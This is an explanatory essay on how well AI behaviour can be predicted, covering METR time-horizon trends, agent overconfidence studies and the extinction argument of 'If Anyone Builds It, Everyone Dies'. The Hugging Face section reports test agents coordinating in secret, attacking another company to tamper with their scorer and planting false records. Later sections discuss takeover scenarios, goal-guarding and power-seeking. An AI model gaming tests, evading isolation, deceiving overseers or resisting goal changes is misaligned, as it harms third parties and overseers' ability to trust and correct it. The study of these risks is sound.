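The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. Plausible systematic errors could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't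 test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which is one possible cause of such an error.

METR's own corrections have had similar effects. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a modelling mistake had inflated the time horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, and fixing it lowered the recent figures by up to 20%. A larger set of tasks, introduced in January 2026, shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

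It is also unclear whether a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming this. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart might then hide real changes in the speed of progress.

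### Benchmark tasks and real work

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliability at all. If b is 1 in the curve, a model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR replies that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks.

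METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each comes with full instructions and a computer can check the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports figures for the company's own research work, which often lacks these features. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

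The technology writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of data to argue that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

Putting OpenAI's four success rates into METR's formula gives some support to both sides. If we use the midpoint of each range of task lengths, the 50% horizon on real work rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The 80% estimates are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved. Still, the figures suggest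 that the benchmark trend predicts growth in what agents can sometimes do on real work much better than growth in what they can do reliably.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

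The predictor doesn't have to be as able as the model to make these forecasts. Someone who can't program can read METR's chart, just as a chess amateur can read a table of ratings. But METR needs people who can complete the tasks, or at least judge how long they would take, so the method gets harder to use as models improve.

### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Experts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced results at that standard in July 2025. An event given an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so this result alone would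 prove little. But both groups had also underestimated how well models would do on several standard tests of mathematics and reading.

Forecasts that researchers make by fitting their own trends can be overtaken much faster. One group measured how well models answer without writing out any reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group then tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

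METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the increase to AI. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) points out that outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

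Greenblatt had been wrong in the other direction a year earlier. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was under two and a half hours, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* he concluded that progress had been somewhat but not much faster than the historical rate. So it would be a mistake to correct for past underestimates by always assuming progress will be faster than forecast.

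### Will it succeed at this task?

A trend is little help in predicting how a model will do on a particular task. If a model scores 80% on a test, we can expect it to get about eight in ten similar questions right, but we can't tell which ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues try to predict a model's result on each question from what the question requires.

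Zhou and colleagues rate every question on eighteen scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and knowledge of the natural sciences. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, explains that the language model GPT-4o assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5, by following a written guide for each scale. A system's results on many rated questions show what level it can handle on each scale. The researchers then train a program, called an assessor, to predict from the ratings whether the system will answer a new question correctly. The assessor also gets a rating for how hard the answer is to guess, since anyone guessing at random has a one-in-four chance of being right on a question with four options.

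Suppose one chemistry question requires knowing the boiling point of an obscure compound, and another requires a long calculation about a familiar one. People might find them equally hard, but a system with wide knowledge and poor arithmetic would probably get only the first right. The ratings could show this difference, but a single difficulty score could not. Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power even for tasks and benchmarks new to the assessor.

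This approach could work for systems more capable than the predictor, because recognising what a question demands is easier than answering it. GPT-4o, for example, can rate the demands of questions that it would get wrong. The method is likely to fail when a system answers a question in a way the rater didn't think of, such as by recalling a published answer to what looks like a reasoning problem.

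*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models predict their own success. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks that each required changes to several files. Separate agents running on the same models estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, or after seeing the finished code. These agents could read the code but not run it.

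| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after seeing the finished code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The estimates were also poor at separating solved tasks from failed ones. Given one task it had solved and one it had failed, the GPT agent gave the solved task the higher estimate 58% of the time after seeing the finished code, compared with 55% for Claude, 51% for Gemini and 50% for random guessing. All three models did slightly better before writing any code, perhaps because plausible-looking code raised their estimates even when it was wrong, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

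Claude's agents grew less confident as they worked. On average, they put their chance of success at 58% a quarter of the way through a task and 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below their true success rate. But their estimates fell about as much on tasks they went on to solve as on tasks they failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting which tasks they would solve.

Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate made them less overconfident. For GPT, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to 30. Adjusting GPT's original estimates with a simple formula fitted to its results reduced the gap to 1 point. Someone who knows how often an agent has succeeded can therefore be far better calibrated than the agent, though calibration alone doesn't reveal which tasks the agent will fail.

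This experiment gave the predictor and the agent the same ability, so it can't show how well a weaker mind predicts a stronger one. It does show, as the chess data did, that being as able as an agent is not enough to predict it. The agents might have done much better if they could have run the code.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Greenblatt, spending a total of six days at OpenAI, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

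In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra later listed what she had got wrong before the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. In fact, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other and thought this might be a garbled account of something harmless. The investigators found more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, all posted in less than a week.

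She was also wrong about the motive. She had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they already had a general way to produce the answers without doing the work. Reading about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, this belief was mistaken. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, or access to more computers.

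A rougher forecast, that some agents would try to pass without doing the task, would have been correct. It would also have been reasonable, since agents had cheated on tests before, usually by changing the test or opening a file of answers. Predicting that hundreds of them would attack another company required knowing that they could talk to each other and what they wrongly believed about the scorer. Dennett had warned in 1971 that the intentional stance fails when the predictor doesn't know what information the machine has. Some agents also deliberately ended their own attempts at the task in order to gather information for the others. Even someone who knew about the agents' communication and mistaken beliefs might not have predicted this, because they might have expected each agent to look after its own score. At least one agent decided not to take part, and *Brief independent investigation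 of agents’ behavior*, the version posted on LessWrong, quotes it calling the activity malicious.

The conclusion about motive rests mainly on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records that agents created on purpose. The ones the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, but Cotra says it is hard to rule out better-hidden cases. The investigation also covered only one week and did not examine why training produced agents that behaved this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to examine that question, among others, and a full investigation could take months.

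The agents worked faster than people, outnumbered any group of observers, and found a way to cheat within four hours. But the investigation didn't compare their skill with that of human security experts, and three people could reconstruct much of what had happened. The incident is therefore better evidence that people can't predict agents whose beliefs and opportunities they don't know than that they can't predict agents smarter than themselves. Whether it supports a theory of catastrophe depends on what that theory predicted beforehand.

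### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hundreds of agents worked for days towards a result that nobody had asked for. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will usually fail like that, by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or as a "hot mess", by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when one averages over all the attempts, and variance is how much the attempts differ from each other. For a numerical answer, the split is

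average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time is right on average, so its squared error of 9 is all from variance. If a model answers 10 half the time and 16 half the time, its average is 13, and its mean squared error of 18 is half from bias and half from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which for these three models is 0, 1 and 0.5.

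This share rose as the models spent longer reasoning and acting, on every task and for every leading model that Hägele and colleagues measured. The effect of model size on incoherence depended on the experiment. They conclude that making models bigger is unlikely to remove incoherence by itself.

A model's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes more consistent and more accurate. If the third model's bias term fell from 9 to 1 and its variance from 9 to 3, its total error would drop from 18 to 4, but its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

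Bias is also an imperfect sign of a goal. A model that learned a wrong date in training will give the same wrong answer every time without having any goal. Conversely, an agent whose goal was to make a project fail could ruin it in a different way on each attempt. The measure would count much of that varied error as incoherence, although the agent's goal never changed. It compares results with what the task-setter wanted, so it can't detect that the results have something else in common.

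The study is more informative about whether agents steer reliably towards a particular result. A goal-directed agent's attempts should end with similar results even if they take different routes. If long attempts end with very different results, the agent is probably not steering well towards any outcome that the test measures, which would make its failures hard to predict for reasons unrelated to superior intelligence.

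Measuring the error also requires knowing the correct result, so the findings come from tasks that people can judge. Applying them to models working beyond human ability is an extrapolation. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to treat long tasks as safe from organised misconduct, even with current models. The agents there had different reasons for joining, and at least one refused, but the message board let them share discoveries and divide up the work, which a model tested alone can't do.

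## How does the argument for catastrophe use the distinction?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and knowledge remotely like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They predict this final state but decline to say when it will come or what will happen on the way. Kraus (2025) quotes the prediction in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and national security publication Lawfare, and considers the thesis unproven.

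### Hard calls and easy calls

In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two sorts of forecast. A hard call depends on details so fine that a small change could reverse the answer. An easy call predicts an endpoint that a process reaches by almost any route. In a review, Adler lists some hard calls that the book avoids: when someone will build superintelligence, whether it will take a new method or just larger language models, and what steps the machine would take to outwit people.

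One of their easy calls is that a person who buys a lottery ticket will not win. Nobody knows which numbers the buyer will choose or which will come up, but if the buyer has to pick six numbers out of 49, only one of about 14 million combinations wins the jackpot. Another easy call is that an ice cube will melt, even though nobody can track its molecules. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their summary of such cases: "we know where almost all paths lead".

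In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares also treat some questions about what is physically possible as easy calls. Birds showed that flight was possible centuries before anyone could have predicted who would build an aeroplane, or when. Likewise, human brains show that intelligence is possible, and no known law of physics prevents machines from being more intelligent than humans.

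*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, applies the distinction to AI. It argues that Vingean uncertainty holds for AIs steering the real world just as it does for Stockfish.

We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because nearly all the equally likely combinations lose, and that Stockfish will win because it chooses moves for their effect on the result. The argument for catastrophe uses both kinds of reasoning. It concludes that a superintelligence would get what it wanted because, like Stockfish, it would choose actions for their effects. It also concludes that what it wanted would leave no place for people, because nearly all possible goals would leave none, just as nearly all lottery combinations lose. The lottery reasoning is less secure, because nobody has a list of the possible goals or knows how likely each one is.

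### The argument in five premises

Adler finds three main claims in the book: a superintelligence would have goals its developers didn't intend, people's survival would get in the way of those goals, and it would be able to kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, also argues that a superintelligence would be goal-directed. Together with the condition that someone builds one, this makes five premises:

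1. Someone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's.
2. It is goal-directed, so it keeps steering the world towards some outcome despite obstacles.
3. Its goals are not the ones its developers intended, and nobody corrects them in time.
4. For almost any goals it might have, the outcome it prefers contains no living people.
5. It is capable enough to bring about that outcome even if people resist.

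If all five premises are true, everyone dies. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. For the argument to reach 90% by itself, each premise would have to be about 98% likely, given the ones before it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim complete certainty. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

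MIRI supports premise 2 by arguing that finishing a long project in a surprising world takes the same abilities as pursuing a goal. The AI has to notice obstacles, change its plans and keep going. Companies also want to sell agents that can do this.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* supports premise 3 by comparing AI training to the evolution of squirrels. Squirrels that stored nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, but that would require a brain that understood winter, food and mating. It was easier for evolution to produce an animal that simply wants to hoard nuts. Similarly, training strengthens whatever most easily improves an AI's measured behaviour. A model rewarded for helping people might learn to seek their approval instead, since both aims fit the training data. According to the paper, chatbots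 that flatter their users are already an example.

This is also why they think nobody can predict the goals. MIRI argues that nobody could have foreseen, from the pressure to survive and reproduce, that people would enjoy slapstick comedy or prefer their ice cream frozen.

The second half of premise 3 depends on what the book, in a passage Adler quotes, calls the gap between before and after. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, so engineers can test it and fix mistakes. After the gap, their methods have to work the first time. Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions in advance, though they can at least pay for another spacecraft if the first crashes.

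### Losing to an unknown method

The book uses the chess example most directly to argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say how. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, a co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, who asks people to imagine chess programs' superiority extended to the whole world, as "a larger chess board". MIRI thinks outmanoeuvring a much smarter opponent would be harder in real life than in chess because real life has so many more options. People could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of the possibilities.

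MIRI describes a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. They would do about 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that their technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make a trip to the shops a hundred times quicker. But it expects the scientists to plan like designers of space probes, who run many cheap simulations and few expensive tests. The scientists might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which would allow faster experiments.

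Predicting defeat without naming the method is reasonable if the capability margin is large enough and the weaker side has no overwhelming advantage. It is hard to establish that both conditions would hold for a superintelligence, which has no record of past contests. According to Kraus, the book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. But the modern military already has its weapons. A new superintelligence might know how to make better weapons than ours, but it would still have to get them built in a world where people control nearly all the factories.

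### Unknown goals and a predicted ending

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will want, and that it will leave no people alive. These claims are consistent because "no living people" describes an enormous range of outcomes. One AI might cover the Earth with solar panels, and another might take it apart for materials. Someone can be confident that one of a million such futures will happen without knowing which.

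In chess, however, we know which final states Stockfish prefers. Knowing the goal was one of the four conditions for predicting a final state, but we cannot predict what an AI would prefer. Premise 4 therefore has to establish that almost all the goals an AI might have lead to human extinction. Without that premise, we could not predict whether people would survive, even if we knew that the AI would get whatever it wanted.

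*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, gives the main argument for premise 4. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that flourishing people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so people will flourish only if the AI cares specifically about their flourishing. MIRI adds that people use land, energy and materials that would help with almost any other goal, and that they could threaten an AI by building a rival. Even an AI that did not see people as a threat might kill them by accident if its rapidly growing industry produced enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable.

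Some critics reply that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, someone who is better at everything can still gain from trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that this argument fails when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a day to the AI, but the AI could get 10 units a day by using the land and energy that keep the person alive to run computers. Trading is better for the AI than ignoring the person, but taking the land and energy is better still. MIRI's example is that people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars.

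MIRI also warns that ignorance about an AI's goals doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. A lottery player either wins or loses, but the chance of winning isn't 50%. MIRI thinks most of the "lottery tickets" humanity could draw are losing ones.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes even odds, but a count of possible goals doesn't give a probability of extinction. Suppose only one possible goal in a million would leave people alive. If training were equally likely to produce any of the goals, the chance of survival would be one in a million. If each favourable goal were a million times likelier than each of the others, the chance would be about one half. Developers try to favour such goals, so the argument also needs premise 3 to show that they will fail.

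Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI with goals very close to the intended ones could still be disastrous. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. An AI that cared a little about people might edit them to suit its taste, or put digital copies of them in a simulation and leave them there.

But people, or something like them, are still alive in these examples, so the argument that human flourishing is a narrow target supports "people won't have a good future" better than it supports "everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares offer the examples as illustrations, and think it far more likely that an AI would consume the Earth for resources. That forecast depends on the AI having a use for nearly everything on the planet.

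Whether the AI would do so depends on what sort of goals it has. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that the argument works if an AI maximises utility, because that makes a large class of goals deadly. It isn't enough for the AI to correct course, since a thermostat does that too and needs no more heat once the room reaches 20°C. So Premise 2 must mean that the AI always has some use for more resources, which is a stronger claim than that it keeps working until it finishes a task.

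The economist Robin Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants who differed from people today. Nobody can predict what distant descendants will want, and they will be much more powerful than we are, so by the same reasoning we could predict that they would kill us. One answer is that human descendants would probably still share many of our values, while an AI might share hardly any. That answer depends on how strong the evidence is that AIs will be so different, and today's models at least learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

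### Asking how it would happen

Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone, and some dismiss the danger if they don't get a convincing plan. But by Vinge's principle, a person who could name the plan a superintelligence would choose could plan as well as it does. The computer scientist Conitzer similarly argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options no human could have dreamed of. No human can give an example of such an option, so he uses an analogy in which ants try to align humans with the ants' interests.

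It is therefore a mistake to demand the winning method before taking the danger seriously, just as it would be a mistake to bet on yourself against Stockfish because nobody can tell you which move will beat you. But chess players have good reason to think Stockfish will find winning moves, because it has found them in many earlier games. Without a record like that, we need some other reason to think a winning method exists. Our inability to describe one is not enough, since a cavalry officer in 1825 could not have described a tank or a working perpetual-motion machine, and only the tank has since been built.

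A specific method can supply part of that evidence. Plagues and nuclear weapons show that killing huge numbers of people is physically possible, and a superintelligence could presumably use any method people can think of. It is much harder to show that an AI could kill everyone if it started with only the access its developers gave it and people were trying to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do describe one method. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. It then builds microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

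*One Extinction Scenario* says its story "isn't a prediction", because each choice can be plausible while the whole sequence is very unlikely. It gives Sable several options at various points to suggest that other routes have the same ending.

They also made the story easier to follow than they think reality would be. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They could have had the developers simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

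Showing that one step in the story would fail doesn't refute the forecast if an AI could find a way around the problem. MIRI argues that an AI could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. If it had a hundred independent plans, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that all of them failed would be about 1 in 170. But if every plan first required the AI to escape from its developers' computers, and it had a 50% chance of escaping, its overall chance of success could be no higher than 50%. An objection to Sable's story therefore matters most when it identifies an obstacle that most other stories would share.

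### Barnett's questions about chess

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, accepts that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the steps before it, as with a chemical reaction. But he has seen no compelling reason to expect AI to lead to one particular outcome almost regardless of how people develop it. He thinks the comparison with Stockfish leaves too many assumptions unstated, and asks what they are.

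Barnett first asks why building an AI would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The usual answer is that both sides need the same resources. AI Impacts gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they may still conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

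Even then, both sides might prefer a deal to a war. Suppose they are disputing 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20, and the AI has a 90% chance of winning the rest. If they fight, the AI can expect 72 units and people 8. Both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gave the AI between 72 and 92. But if the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1 unit, it would not accept less than 99. So a larger capability margin leaves people with less to gain from bargaining. They would also need some way to make the AI keep to the deal.

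Barnett also questions treating all humans as one player and all AIs as the other. People disagree about almost everything, and AIs with different goals might oppose one another. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to make deals with each other that exclude people, because people won't know how to keep any AI on their side.

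The agents at Hugging Face provide some evidence for both views. Hundreds joined the same attack unprompted, but at least one refused. They were supposed to be working on similar tasks for the same company, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what AIs from rival companies would do.

Barnett wonders whether the AI would want to win, since it might not be an agent or might not want that sort of outcome. Premise 2 addresses the first possibility and premise 4 the second. The chess example supports neither premise, because Stockfish's goal was never in doubt.

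His last question is what "winning" would mean. An AI might win by getting more resources than people have, which wouldn't require killing anyone. Stockfish usually wins with some of its opponent's pieces still on the board. MIRI's best reply is that an AI could kill people without aiming to. MIRI compares them to crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy because they want the land. That is a real danger if the AI keeps expanding, but people have taken over much of the Earth's land without wiping out most other species. Once again the forecast of extinction relies on premise 4. The chess comparison gives good support to only one part of premise 5, the claim that a much more capable opponent can win by means nobody foresees.

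### The Lawfare review's three questions

Kraus thinks the argument leaves three questions open, but doesn't claim that it is wrong. The first is how hard it would be to give a superintelligence the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to designing space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against attackers, all fields where small errors can be disastrous. Kraus replies that other comparisons make the problem look easier. Engineers can pause AI training, test the results and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution.

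Kraus is optimistic mainly because AI systems could help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are correct. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a middle stage in which AIs are capable enough to contribute good ideas but safe enough to work with. Such AIs would help most if people could check a solution more easily than they could find one. Checking is often easier for mathematical proofs, but a proposal for controlling a superintelligence might pass every available test and still fail after the gap.

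The second question is whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in taking over. Kraus suggests that cheap language models could continuously check a more powerful system's memory, outputs and emails for signs of a plot. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make Sable's early steps harder. These measures wouldn't have to defeat a mature superintelligence if they caught a weaker system first, and they would affect many possible routes to a takeover.

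The third question is what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Kraus finds parts of the Sable story implausible because the rest of the world hardly reacts. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus says it would take another book to assess that claim.

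Kraus also asks why there should be a sharp break between AIs that people can safely study and the first one that could kill everyone. If abilities improve gradually, researchers might be able to use each generation to make the next one safer. That could change the outcome as well as the path to it, because Yudkowsky and Soares make their forecast only for a superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding. If years of warnings and research gave developers much better methods, the forecast would no longer apply.

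## Can the final state be predicted when the agent's goals are unknown?

People can predict that Stockfish will win because they know it is trying to. If nobody knows an AI's goal, a predictor has to either work it out, most obviously from the AI's design and past behaviour, or show that nearly every goal leads to the same final state. The argument for catastrophe relies more on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving.

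### What the design reveals

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. The code scored chess positions and searched for moves that led to good ones.

To build a modern AI system, engineers write a scoring rule and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour scores well. The finished network contains no line of code that specifies a goal. *Grown, Not Crafted*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contrasts such systems with traditional handcrafted software.

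The scoring rule is some evidence of what the network will aim for, but it can mislead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. The rule failed to capture what the designers wanted. Even a good rule may leave the network with a different goal that scored just as well in training. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, which nobody could have predicted from the rule alone.

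### What behaviour reveals

A predictor could instead try to infer an agent's goals from its actions. But an action depends on both the agent's goal and how well the agent plans, and the predictor sees only the action. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Armstrong and Mindermann, shows that different goals can explain the same behaviour. Let R be a goal that gives every action a score. A perfect planner takes the action with the highest score. An "anti-rational" planner takes the action with the lowest score, so with goal −R it does exactly what the perfect planner does with R. A third planner ignores its goal and follows a fixed list of responses. If that list prescribes the same actions, the behaviour is compatible with any goal.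 Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same actions in every situation.

Occam's razor, the usual remedy, favours the simplest explanation, which may not be the one that correctly identifies the agent's goal. The anti-rational explanation is hardly more complicated than the ordinary one, since it only reverses the goal and the planner. An explanation that lists what an agent does, without mentioning a goal, can be simpler than one that also separates the agent's goal from its mistakes.

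Kasparov's wins are consistent with his trying to win, but also with his trying to lose and being bad at it. People reject the second explanation because they assume that others are fairly good at getting what they want. This assumption is safer for a highly capable agent than for a clumsy one, so this particular difficulty in inferring goals may shrink as AI improves.

Improvement also doesn't remove the difficulty of inferring an agent's goals from its past behaviour. We can't use that behaviour to distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same actions in every situation the agent has met so far. An agent that knows people are testing it may also behave well to stop them from changing it. Thorstad points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to benefit from telling us.

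### Intermediate goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a highly intelligent machine built to compute the digits of π would not decide that this was a stupid goal and take up art instead. If Bostrom is right, we cannot infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence alone.

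Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro think we can predict many of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal. One is survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the well-known example that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A machine that wants to make paperclips also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because fewer paperclips would result. It has reasons to improve its abilities and to acquire money, energy and computers, and these would be much the same if it wanted to make staples.

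Anyone going abroad needs a passport, so we can expect a traveller with an expired one to renew it, even if we don't know where they are going. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would similarly want resources and safety, whatever its final goal.

In his statement of instrumental convergence, he claims that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the dispute is about whether this conclusion is true.

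### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is. Later rewards count for less when γ is lower.

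A small decision tree illustrates the argument. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down and stays in a state called Off forever. If it goes right, it enters a hall with doors to a library, a garden and a workshop, and it stays forever in whichever one it chooses. The agent is assumed to be so patient that only the state where it ends up matters to it.

Now give the four final states rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them.

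| State with the reward of 10 | Number of assignments | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Left |
| Library | 6 | Right |
| Garden | 6 | Right |
| Workshop | 6 | Right |

The agent goes right in 18 of the 24 cases, whatever the exact rewards, as long as they are all different. Swapping the rewards of Off and the library turns any assignment where Off is best into one where the library is best. Every assignment that sends the agent left therefore has a partner that sends it right. The agent also goes right when the garden or the workshop has the highest reward.

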